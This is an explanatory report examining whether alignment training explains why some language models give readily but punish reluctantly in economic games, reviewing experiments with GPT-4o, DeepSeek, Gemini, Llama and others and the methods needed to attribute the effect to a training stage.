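# Attributing reciprocity asymmetries in language models to alignment training

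## What are reciprocity and alignment training, and what would link them?

Reciprocity is the tendency to answer kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Economists study it through small games played for money or points, in which each player's choice affects what the others earn. Researchers now use the same games with large language models by writing the rules into a prompt, asking for a choice, and repeating the question many times because the answers vary. In this work, models tuned to act as assistants have gained a reputation for giving freely and seldom punishing a partner who treats them unfairly.

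One popular explanation for reciprocity asymmetries in language models is alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model helpful, harmless and honest. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) suggest reinforcement learning on human prosocial values as a possible high-level explanation for the cooperation they saw in several models, but they did not test it. A test needs a precise account of both the behaviour and the training, because vagueness about either can make the explanation look better supported than it is.

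### Five kinds of behaviour

The teaching site EconPort quotes two definitions of reciprocity from the economics literature. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) describe people who respond to friendly actions more cooperatively than self-interest predicts, and to hostile actions more nastily. James Cox and Cary Deck (2002) add that the person must act generously or harmfully because the other person's intentional behaviour seemed beneficial or harmful. This motive matters here because someone who is nice to everybody will also be nice to kind people, without reciprocating their kindness.

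Positive reciprocity means treating a partner better because the partner was kind, and negative reciprocity means treating a partner worse because the partner was unkind. Unconditional generosity means giving regardless of what the partner did.

Negative reciprocity can take the form of costly punishment, in which a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce another player's, or withdrawal, in which a player stops cooperating after a partner defects but gives up nothing to reduce the partner's payoff. In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher Francesco Guala makes a related distinction between two theories of human cooperation. In his account, theorists of "weak" reciprocity stress long-term benefits and ways of deterring free-riders that require little sacrifice, while theorists of "strong" reciprocity hold that costly punishment can sustain cooperation even between people who meet only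 once.

Not every author distinguishes the two forms. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, describe an actor who "punishes by withdrawing cooperation". Under this ordinary usage, a model that stops cooperating with a defector but never gives up any of its own payoff to hurt one would count as a punisher, but as a non-punisher in an experiment on costly punishment.

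### The games and their payoffs

Li and Shirado's prompts supply convenient numbers for most of the standard games. Unless noted otherwise, the payoffs below are theirs.

In the **dictator game**, one player holds 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. If the player gives 40, the player keeps 60 and the partner gets 40. The partner has not acted beforehand and cannot respond, so the gift measures unconditional generosity.

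In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each hold 100 points and choose at the same time whether to give them to the other player or keep them. Each receives double what the other gives. If both give, each ends with 200 points, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 300. A player therefore ends with more by keeping, whatever the other does.

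The **public goods game** extends the same conflict to a group. Four players each hold 100 points and either contribute them to a common project or keep them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and splits the total evenly among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. If one player keeps the points and the other three contribute, the free-rider ends with 250 and the others with 150 each. When people play either game once, without knowing the others' choices, cooperation reflects both generosity and a guess about what the others will do. When they play repeatedly and learn the result of each round, the games also measure conditional behaviour, meaning whether a player keeps cooperating with cooperators and stops cooperating with defectors.

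The **trust game**, also known as the investment game, is the usual test of positive reciprocity. In a simple version, the first player has 10 points and may send any of them to the second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player may return any part of the total. If the first player sends all 10, the second receives 30, and returning half leaves both with 15. A second player who cared only about their own points would return nothing, and a first player who expected that would send nothing. The amount sent reflects trust and the share returned reflects positive reciprocity, though both also reflect generosity. Li and Shirado left out the trust game and used the prisoner's dilemma instead.

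The **ultimatum game** measures willingness to punish. A proposer with 100 points offers some of them to a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of 20 gives up 20 points to take 80 from the proposer. Li and Shirado asked each model for its minimum acceptable offer. A higher minimum means more willingness to punish, while a responder who cared only about its own points would accept anything above zero.

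Two further games make the punishment explicit. In **second-party punishment**, the victim decides whether to punish. Both players start with 100 points and can give 50, which the experimenter doubles for the recipient. Li and Shirado told the model that it had given and its partner had not, so the model held 50 points and the partner 200. The model could then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In **third-party punishment**, a bystander decides. One participant takes from another, gaining 30 points while the victim loses 50, and the model can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. The penalty cancels the taker's gain but does nothing for the victim. Both games measure costly punishment, but the punisher in the second has suffered no unkindness, so the punishment is better described as enforcing a norm than as returning a wrong.

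### Why reciprocity has to be a difference

Most of these scores mix several motives. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separates them in the trust game by comparing it with two matching dictator games. In one, the second player cannot return anything, so whatever the first player sends cannot be an investment. In the other, the first player makes no choice. The second player starts from the same position that a first player's transfer would have created and decides how much to pass back. According to EconPort, the comparison separates returns that come from positive reciprocity from returns that come from a general concern for others.

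The second control supplies the neutral partner, someone with the same points as the kind partner who did nothing to earn gratitude. With that partner in place, each form of reciprocity becomes a subtraction:

*Positive reciprocity = share returned after a kind transfer − share returned to a neutral partner*

*Negative reciprocity = punishment of an unkind partner − punishment of a neutral partner*

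Withdrawal fits the same pattern with the sign turned round: cooperation with a neutral partner, minus cooperation with a partner who has defected.

Suppose a model returns 50% after a kind transfer and 48% after a neutral one, so its positive reciprocity is 2 percentage points. The model is generous but barely reciprocal. An experimenter who ran only the trust game would see just the 50% return and might well call the model highly reciprocal. A second hypothetical model returns less in both cases, 35% after a kind transfer and 10% after a neutral one, but its positive reciprocity is 25 points.

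The subtraction works the same way for punishment. Suppose a responder rejects an 80–20 split in 60% of trials when a partner proposed it, and in 25% when a computer drew it at random. Negative reciprocity accounts for the 35-point difference. The remaining 25 points cannot be retaliation, since nobody was unkind, and probably reflect a dislike of unequal outcomes. *Reciprocal Motives* applies this reasoning to people, using a small ultimatum game and two dictator controls, because a responder may reject an uneven proposal for either reason.

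| Game | Raw score | Neutral comparison | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Share given | None needed, as the partner has not acted | Unconditional generosity |
| Trust, second player | Share returned | The same sum, with no choice by the first player | Positive reciprocity |
| Ultimatum, responder | Rejection rate for a given split | The same split, drawn by chance | Negative reciprocity, through costly punishment |
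| Repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods | Cooperation after a defection | Cooperation after a move that chance decided | Withdrawal |
| Second-party punishment | Rate of paying to punish | A partner who was unable to give | Negative reciprocity, through costly punishment |
| Third-party punishment | Rate of paying to punish | A participant who gained the same points by chance | Norm enforcement |

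Measuring reciprocity by differences in how a model treats its partners also has weaknesses. A model that already gives half to a neutral partner has little room to give more to a kind one, at least if it treats an even split as the limit, so high generosity can push measured positive reciprocity towards zero. A negative reciprocity of zero can mean that the model punishes nobody or that it punishes everybody equally. Interpreting either the levels or the differences therefore requires both.

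The two differences also come in different units. Ten points of a returned share are not equivalent to ten points of a rejection rate, so subtracting one difference from the other gives no meaningful "asymmetry score". Researchers can instead track each difference separately across versions of a model and see whether they diverge.

Li and Shirado's punishment games have no neutral condition. Their prompts describe only a partner who kept the points or a participant who took them. The resulting rates measure how often a model pays to punish, but not how much of that punishment is a response to unkindness.

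### Do rewarding and punishing go together in people?

If giving and punishing went together, a change in a model's giving would be a fair hint about its punishing. Several theories assume that they do. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, point out that standard economic models of reciprocity give each person a single parameter that governs both rewarding and punishing. Models of inequality aversion likewise predict that purely self-interested people will do neither unless they benefit from it. The assumption is reasonable, because punishing a free-rider leaves the punisher worse off and helps the group, so it looks like a kind of cooperation.

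Weber and colleagues tested the assumption in two phases. They first classified people by how their contributions would depend on what others contributed, which removes the effect of optimism or pessimism about the group. About 49% were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, and about 27% were free-riders, who contribute nothing regardless. The participants then played a public goods game once. Without punishment, the two types behaved as expected: conditional cooperators contributed 7.39 units on average and free-riders 1.85. With punishment available, 57% of the free-riders who met someone contributing less than themselves paid to punish, against 44% of the conditional cooperators. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison included only 46 people, too few to establish that the two types punish equally, but it does not support the prediction that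 free-riders leave punishment to others. A second, larger study also found that the two types punished similarly.

Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) had earlier reached the same result with other games in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*. They found no correlation between people's tendency to reject unfair offers and their prosocial behaviour in the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, including how much they repaid trust. From what participants said afterwards, they concluded that rejection may be a way of refusing an inferior status. Anger may also explain rejection. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* contrasts the view that people reject offers because they prefer punishment or equality with the view that emotion overrides their self-interest. A person's minimum acceptable offer is not enough to tell which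 of these explanations is correct.

Li and Shirado adapted their set of games from a 2014 study of people by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand. It found that a person who cooperates in one game tends to cooperate in others, even months later, but that cooperation is not correlated with norm-enforcing punishment. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) studied adults who had been extraordinarily altruistic outside the laboratory. These adults did not punish more often than a comparison group in the ultimatum game, although one questionnaire measure of altruism predicted punishment.

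The largest body of data comes from *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure positive reciprocity, the survey asked people how willing they were to return a favour and how valuable a gift they would give a stranger who had helped them when they were lost. To measure negative reciprocity, it asked how willing they were to take revenge and to punish unfair behaviour, even if it left them worse off. Across countries, positive reciprocity had a correlation of 0.71 with altruism and −0.15 with negative reciprocity, and the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across individuals within countries, the correlation between the two forms of reciprocity was only 0.01.

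These are hypothetical answers and self-descriptions, and the gift question has no neutral partner, so some of the link between positive reciprocity and altruism may come from measuring generosity twice. That would not explain why punishment is separate. Weber and colleagues acknowledge, however, that in many earlier experiments the people who cooperated were also the ones who punished. They argue that most of those experiments inferred people's dispositions from how they behaved under the threat of punishment, when even a selfish player has reason to contribute. On balance, the human evidence favours treating willingness to cooperate and willingness to punish as separate traits.

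People can also show the asymmetry in reciprocity that researchers attribute to language models. Across two studies, *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports consistent evidence of positive reciprocity but not of negative reciprocity. A model could therefore acquire an asymmetry by imitating people, without alignment training. The finding also means that a change in giving does not prove a change in punishing.

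### How developers train a language model

**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers train a neural network on a vast collection of web pages, books and code to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more likely. The resulting base model continues documents but does not consistently answer questions. Given the rules of the dictator game, it might produce a choice, another exam question or a paragraph from a research article. Its training text probably includes many descriptions of these games and a great deal of human writing about gratitude, fairness and revenge, so it may have tendencies in the games before anyone trains it as an assistant.

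**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) is usually the next step. Developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the base model further to reproduce those answers. The model still learns by predicting text in much the same way, but the text is different. It learns the format of a conversation, the manner of an assistant and the kinds of request to refuse. The examples can affect how the model plays economic games even if they never mention such games. For instance, a model that has learned to answer every prompt as a courteous assistant may carry that courtesy into a decision about how to divide points.

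**Preference training** uses comparisons in which people, or another model acting as judge, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Suspicion about reciprocity asymmetries tends to fall on this stage because judges who mark down hostile or vindictive answers might produce a model that is reluctant to retaliate in a game. But the same judges might also prefer answers that reason fairly about an unfair offer, and the method does not determine in advance which preference will generalise.

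**Reinforcement learning for reasoning** trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, typically in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, and developers reward it when the final answer is right. This is part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining, but this report does not count it as alignment training because it rewards correctness rather than helpfulness or harmlessness. It can still alter social behaviour. Li and Shirado found that the reasoning versions of models generally cooperated less than their ordinary counterparts, with mixed effects on punishment. A released model that has been through all four stages may therefore have been subject to opposing influences.

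### What it would take to blame alignment training

To attribute an effect to one step of training, researchers need to compare models from one lineage, which is a base model and the checkpoints that developers trained from it. Two models from the same company may differ in pretraining text, size and architecture, and any of these could change how they play games. Li and Shirado compared pairs such as GPT-4o and o1 and assumed, from the close release dates, that the members of each family share foundations in data and algorithms. That assumption may be adequate for a broad comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, but it is too weak for attributing an effect to a single training step.

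Each checkpoint also has to play the same game, with the same payoffs and the same neutral partner. This is difficult because a prompt that suits an assistant may not get a base model to produce a choice. If researchers rewrite the prompt for the base model, both the prompt and the training differ between checkpoints.

The change should then appear at an identifiable stage. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that a base model returns 35% after a kind transfer and 20% after a neutral one. After supervised fine-tuning it returns 45% and 40%, and after preference training 50% and 48%. Positive reciprocity, the gap between the two, has fallen from 15 points to 5 and then to 2, while giving to neutral partners has more than doubled. Someone who tested only the first and last checkpoints could correctly say that post-training made this model more generous and less reciprocal, but would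 be mostly wrong to blame RLHF for the lost reciprocity, because 10 of the 13 points were lost during supervised fine-tuning. These figures don't measure punishment, which needs its own series of measurements.

Finally, researchers have to rule out other causes. If the base model already gives freely and declines to punish, the pattern probably comes from the pretraining text, and alignment training has at most preserved or strengthened it. If a tuned model refuses to "punish" but readily makes the same payment when it is described neutrally, the model is avoiding words that sound harmful, and its willingness to retaliate may be intact. The test can also mislead. In Li and Shirado's two-option prompts, the cooperative or punishing choice is always Option A, so a model that tends to pick the first option would appear to both cooperate and punish readily. Swapping the labels would reveal this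 bias.

Even when a change in reciprocity can be clearly traced to a known training stage, its cause remains somewhat unclear, because a single round of fine-tuning changes a model's format, tone and refusals at once. The most direct evidence would come from training two copies of the same checkpoint on data that differ in only one respect, such as how forgiving the preferred answers are, and then giving both copies the same games.

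## Do tuned models give readily and punish reluctantly?

Some tuned models give readily and punish reluctantly in some games. GPT-4o is the clearest case. In one experiment, it gave a stranger half of its money every time and would have accepted a stranger's offer of one dollar out of a hundred. Other models keep their points and punish eagerly, and a few either give and punish readily or do neither.

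Whether a model gives "readily" or punishes "reluctantly" depends on the standard of comparison, which could be how people play the same game or how a player who cared only about their own payoff would play it. That self-interested player would never give up points to help or punish a partner, so a gift is evidence of generosity, while a failure to punish could come from forgiveness or self-interest. The asymmetry needs a special explanation only in a model that gives up its own points to help a partner but not to hurt one.

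The other punishment experiments described below, like Li and Shirado's games, have no neutral partner, so they measure levels of costly punishment rather than negative reciprocity.

### Six games with the same models

Li and Shirado ran each of their six games 100 times with each model. They paired ordinary models with reasoning models. The table gives the results for three of their four model families, with the reasoning model second in each pair.

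| Game | GPT-4o | o1 | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: average points given, out of 100 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 29.7 | 48.8 | 27.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 95 | 16 | 96 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Public goods: contributed | 96 | 20 | 100 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Ultimatum: average minimum acceptable offer, out of 100 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
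| Second-party: punished | 13 | 4 | 100 | 74 | 90 | 79 |
| Third-party: punished | 98 | 59 | 100 | 81 | 95 | 100 |

GPT-4o fits the reputation in most of these games. It gives half in the dictator game, cooperates in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, and punishes a partner who gave it nothing in only 13 of 100 cases. When the victim is somebody else, however, it punishes in 98 of 100. The punishing option has the same wording and requires the same sacrifice in both games, so GPT-4o has no general aversion to removing another player's points. But the games differ in the offence as well as the victim, since the partner in the second-party game declines to give, while the offender in the third-party game takes points from someone. The results therefore cannot show which difference explains the gap.

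Gemini-2.0-Flash almost always cooperates and punishes every time, so it shows no asymmetry in the two-option games. The fixed order of the options may partly explain this result, since the model chose Option A, which was listed first, in 396 of 400 trials. A bias towards the first option cannot explain the other five models' choices, because how often they chose Option A varies widely from game to game.

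DeepSeek-V3 shows the reverse asymmetry, cooperating in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and punishing in 90 of 100 second-party cases. Yet as a dictator it gives away 48.8 points, about as much as GPT-4o. A preference for equal outcomes would fit all three results. A dictator starts with everything, so giving half makes the players equal. In the prisoner's dilemma they already start equal, and a player who gives may end with nothing while the partner has 300. In the second-party game the partner is 150 points ahead, and punishing narrows the gap. DeepSeek-V3 may also cooperate rarely because it expects its partner to keep the points, which isn't a consideration in the dictator game, where the partner makes no choice.

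The reasoning models give less than their ordinary counterparts in every cooperation game, but they don't all punish reluctantly. OpenAI's o1 cooperates in only 16 prisoner's dilemmas and punishes in only 4 cases as the victim (second-party punishment), yet it gives away 42 points on average as a dictator and punishes in 59 cases as a bystander (third-party punishment). DeepSeek-R1 never cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, and it punishes in 79 cases as the victim and 100 as a bystander. In the fourth family, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperates in all 100 prisoner's dilemmas and 99 public goods games, and in 96 and 93 with extended thinking on. Extended thinking makes it punish less as the victim but more as a bystander.

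### The same model as dictator and responder

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, compared four tuned models with people, collecting 100 valid answers from each model in each role. Two of the four, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, showed the full asymmetry, giving more than people as dictators and being willing to accept less than people as responders. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than people but was not willing to accept less, while Llama-3.1-8B was willing to accept less but did not give significantly more. Qwen's generosity did not extend to the public goods game, where it contributed less than people did.

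GPT-4o gave $50 in every dictator game and set its minimum acceptable offer at $1 in every ultimatum game. Li and Shirado's version of the question had produced an average minimum of 10 points, so the exact figure depends on the prompt and perhaps on the model version. Wang and colleagues also found that replacing open answers with a list of 21 options significantly changed 55% of their results.

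A standard economic model shows how unusual GPT-4o's pair of answers is. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, published in 1999, describes a player's satisfaction with an outcome as follows:

*own payoff − α × (points behind the partner) − β × (points ahead of the partner)*

Here α measures how much the player dislikes having less than the partner, and β how much the player dislikes having more. Each point a dictator gives away lowers their own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so a dictator gives half only if β is at least 0.5. A responder who accepts 1 point while the proposer keeps 99 ends up 98 points behind, so accepting is at least as good as getting nothing only if α is no more than 1/98, or about 0.01. GPT-4o's answers therefore imply a strong dislike of having more than a stranger and almost no dislike of having less. Fehr and Schmidt assumed the opposite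 about people, that they mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

The same arithmetic partly explains GPT-4o's behavior in Li and Shirado's punishment games. In the second-party game, the punisher gives up 6 points to narrow the gap from 150 points to 126, which is worthwhile only if α exceeds 0.25. With an α of 0.01, GPT-4o should rarely punish as a victim, and it rarely did. The arithmetic does not predict the third-party result. In the three-player version of the model, even the highest β that Fehr and Schmidt allow would make that punishment worth only about 3 points to GPT-4o, half of what it gives up. Enforcing a norm against taking explains that result better than a taste for equal outcomes does.

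Gemini-2.0-Flash's average minimum offer of 9.2 implies an α of about 0.11, too low to justify second-party punishment, yet the model punished every time. The extra punishment could be retaliation against an unkind partner, which would be true negative reciprocity, or the habit of choosing Option A.

### Offers and minimum shares in the ultimatum game

Several studies from 2026 use the ultimatum game to measure both generosity, through the proposer's offer, and willingness to punish, through the minimum the responder will accept. The responder's minimum is a reasonable measure of costly punishment, but the offer is a poor measure of unconditional generosity because a proposer may offer more just to avoid rejection.

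Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave both roles to six tuned models. They varied the stake ($10 to $10,000), whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a human or an AI. Averaged across these conditions, the results differ widely between models.

| Model | Average offer (% of the total) | Average minimum acceptable share (%) |
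|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |

People offer slightly more than 40% on average, and their most common offer is half. If tuned models generally gave freely and punished reluctantly, they would combine high offers with low minimums. In these six models, those that offer more mostly demand more too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but nothing here suggests a general asymmetry. GPT-5 mini acts almost purely in its own interest in both roles, and Mistral-7B offers more than half while demanding nearly half. Llama-3.3-70B comes closest to the expected pattern, with an offer in the human range and a low minimum.

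Averaging across roles also hides large differences in a model's behavior. Llama-3.2-3B usually demands at least half, but when it plays for itself against another AI, it accepts almost anything and offers around 70% of a $10 stake. It therefore shows the asymmetry only in that condition. Llama-3.3-70B offers roughly 92% of a $10 stake when it plays for itself against another AI, but about 20% when it advises a person.

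Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF may have made some models too polite, and so too generous. The models' stated reasons for their offers point to a different explanation, since most treated rejection as the main danger and a generous offer as the safe choice. Mistral-7B, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and called this fair, although an even split would surely have been safe enough. In the version of their paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the "altruistic" offers reflect the risk of rejection. As they warn there, a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced its choice. But as long as fear of rejection could explain the offers, an offer above half does not establish unconditional generosity.

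Comparing each model's offer in the ultimatum game with its gift in the dictator game, where the partner cannot reject anything, helps show whether the threat of rejection drives the offer. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison for ten leading models and found that only five offered more in the ultimatum game. The threat of rejection does not seem to drive the offers of the other five. Four of the ten models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the stake, so only a minority reliably fit the claim that tuned models give readily.

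People punish low offers less often than the phrase "reluctant to punish" might suggest. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 81% of people accepted an offer of €8 out of €40, and that 17 open models accepted it in 80% of trials. The 80% is an average over prompts that gave the models personalities ranging from fair-minded to ruthless, so it doesn't measure their default behavior. Acceptance differed surprisingly little between models described as fair and cooperative (69%) and those described as ruthless (75%), although their written reasons shifted from fairness to gain.

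The choice of model mattered far more. Five of the 17 models accepted the unfair split every time, while an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 accepted it in only about 20% of trials. The missing safety training may explain that low rate, but so may the model's age or pretraining, which also differ from the others', and one model isn't enough to separate these causes. In a smaller test of 200 trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 accepted every time, regardless of its personality.

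### Why finished products cannot identify the cause

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) makes the most direct claim about training. The paper repeats Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, which is within the human range, and none showed the extreme generosity or selfishness seen in the earlier set of models. Gu infers that alignment training has pulled the models towards human norms, and goes further, arguing that repeated rounds of RLHF lead models to behave as if they were human.

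The inference does not follow, because Araujo and Uhlig's six models, like ChatGPT, had already been through post-training. The mere presence of alignment training therefore cannot explain the difference between a 3-billion-parameter Llama and the current ChatGPT. The amount or kind of alignment training could explain it, as Gu believes, but so could size, pretraining text, reinforcement learning for reasoning, or the hidden instructions that companies add to their consumer products.

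Pretraining alone could also produce Gu's result. Human writing about the ultimatum game is full of offers between 40% and 50%, so a base model that reproduced them would get much the same result. Araujo and Uhlig thought their own human-like results might likewise come from training data dominated by human text. Both explanations predict an offer of 40%, so the result can't distinguish between them without a base model for comparison.

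Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF pushes offers above half, whereas Gu credits it with bringing offers back down to the human range. Both could be right if early rounds of training overshot and later rounds corrected for it. But an explanation that covers both excessive and ordinary generosity needs to specify which kind of training produces which result, and neither paper tests that.

Gu's results for responders are more informative about the behaviour itself. Minimum acceptable shares rose by 11 to 26 percentage points when a model acted for a human. If that result holds up, some of the reluctance to punish comes from models playing for themselves. This may be because a model has no use for the money and so has little reason to resent a small share. Araujo and Uhlig's results varied more across models. Acting for a person raised the minimum by about 30 points in Llama-3.2-3B but lowered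 it by about 10 in Llama-3.3-70B.

### Generous returns in the trust game

None of the results so far measures positive reciprocity, but the trust game comes closer to doing so. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in this game between November 2023 and January 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Both players began with 12 points. The sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the receiver could return points from both the tripled transfer and their own initial 12.

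In a single round, the models returned between 23% and 32% of the points they held, while a comparison group of 82 women returned 17%. A receiver who is sent 8 points, which are tripled to 24, holds 36 including the 12 they already had. Returning 32%, the top of the models' range, leaves the receiver with about 24 points and the sender with about 16. Returning 17% leaves the receiver with about 30 and the sender with about 10. The models were more generous than the women, but they still kept the larger share.

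In the six-round games that Ou and colleagues ran, the models' generosity hardly depended on what the sender had done. When a human sender transferred 10 percentage points more of their endowment, the human receiver returned about 3 points more. The corresponding increase was 1 point for Claude, 0.3 for Bard and 0.2 for ChatGPT-4, and the ChatGPT-4 figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a variant where a die roll could end the game early, ChatGPT-4 became slightly more responsive and Bard's response changed direction.

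Senders can withdraw cooperation by cutting their next transfer. Human senders raised theirs by about 14 points after a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, and cut it correspondingly after a stingy return. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely reacted, and Claude tended to send slightly less after a generous return. The models therefore showed no asymmetry between rewarding and punishing, because they did very little of either. The set-up may have contributed. Each model played both sides of several games within a single reply, so its partner was never really another player, and the amounts varied much less than they do between people.

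Newer models may not expect much generosity from others. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested 20 tuned models between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed each model five past exchanges from a trust game and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. They then generated five new exchanges from its answer, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times, so that its answers depended less on the starting examples and more on its own expectations. In experiments with people, receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount on average. GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less than the human average.

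A model's expectations about others don't measure what it would return itself. Yan and colleagues tested the link between the two in GPT-4.1 by showing it one earlier exchange and then making it the receiver. A prediction that combined this exchange with GPT-4.1's elicited expectations correlated at 0.82 with the amounts it returned. A prediction that used the exchange but assumed no particular expectations did almost as well, at 0.79. GPT-4.1 seems to have followed the example it was shown, which is closer to copying a norm than to repaying a kindness.

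### Forgiveness and withdrawal in repeated games

Models also have a reputation for forgiving partners who betray them. The evidence comes mostly from older models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it measures withdrawal of cooperation, not costly punishment.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents who defected in most rounds, but it switched abruptly to cooperating nearly all the time when the opponent's defection rate was below 30%. GPT-3.5 made a similar change more gradually. Llama 3 was much harsher, cooperating in fewer than 30% of rounds against any opponent who ever defected and close to 100% against one who never did.

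All three therefore treated cooperative opponents better than hostile ones, but only two were forgiving, and only within limits. None was slow to defect, quick to retaliate and ready to forgive against the same opponent. The tit-for-tat strategy, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, has all three traits and has done well in computer tournaments.

The best-known evidence against tuned models being forgiving comes from GPT-4. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired it for ten rounds with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. The result held when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the units of the payoffs.

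This behaviour may be better described as exploiting a harmless partner than as "unforgiving". In the journal version of *Playing repeated games with large language models*, a player facing a cooperator earns 8 points by cooperating and 10 by defecting. Once the program had begun to cooperate, GPT-4 therefore earned an extra 2 points per round by continuing to defect. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected from the start, before the other player had done so.

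In another version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it resumed cooperation in the third round. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a neutral partner, because it offers an innocent explanation for the same defection. GPT-4's different response suggests that its withdrawal of cooperation depended partly on whether the defection seemed deliberate, as negative reciprocity requires. But the evidence is slight. Akata and colleagues set the model to give its most likely answer every time, so each prompt produced one course of play rather than a distribution of choices.

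GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, withdraws too. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. When all four were GPT-4o, contributions stayed very high. When some were o1, which contributed far less at the start, GPT-4o's contributions fell from round to round, and they fell faster the more o1 players there were. Yet GPT-4o had paid to punish an ungenerous partner in only 13 of 100 cases, so a model's forgiveness in one kind of test is little evidence of how it will behave in the other.

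### Where the asymmetry holds

The case is strongest for GPT-4o when it is the injured party. It gives half in the dictator game, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, and rarely pays to punish in the ultimatum game or in second-party punishment. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same combination in the dictator and ultimatum games, though in a single experiment. Llama-3.3-70B on average, and Llama-3.2-3B when it plays on its own behalf against another AI, may also fit the pattern, but the only evidence of their generosity is their ultimatum offers, which they may have made partly to avoid rejection.

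Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always punish an ungenerous partner when given a direct opportunity. They appear to give readily but punish reluctantly if we consider only the dictator-game gifts and minimum acceptable offers that Li and Shirado recorded. Most of the 2026 experiments use only the ultimatum game, which offers no such direct opportunity, so they could be missing the same willingness to punish in newer models.

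Researchers have better evidence that those newer models are reluctant to punish than that they are generous. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini accept almost any offer, but GPT-5 mini offers less than a tenth of the money, and GPT-5.1 proposed an even split only when its assigned personality was at the fair end of the scale. The consumer products that Gu tested offer about as much as people do. A self-interested player would keep most of the money and accept any offer, so a model that does the same can be explained without a theory about kindness and retaliation.

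## Can a base model and a tuned model be compared fairly?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version avoids the main weakness of comparing finished products. But the two answer questions differently, and this can look like a difference in how they treat a partner. Some testing faults would produce the reputed asymmetry, more giving and less punishing, in a model whose dispositions had not changed, while others would hide a real change.

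### Random answers

Suppose a base model plays the responder in an ultimatum game. In 40% of trials it fails to follow the question and accepts or rejects at random. In the other 60% it rejects 30% of unfair offers and no fair ones. An experimenter would see these rejection rates:

*Unfair offers: (0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 38%*

*Fair offers: (0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 0%) = 20%*

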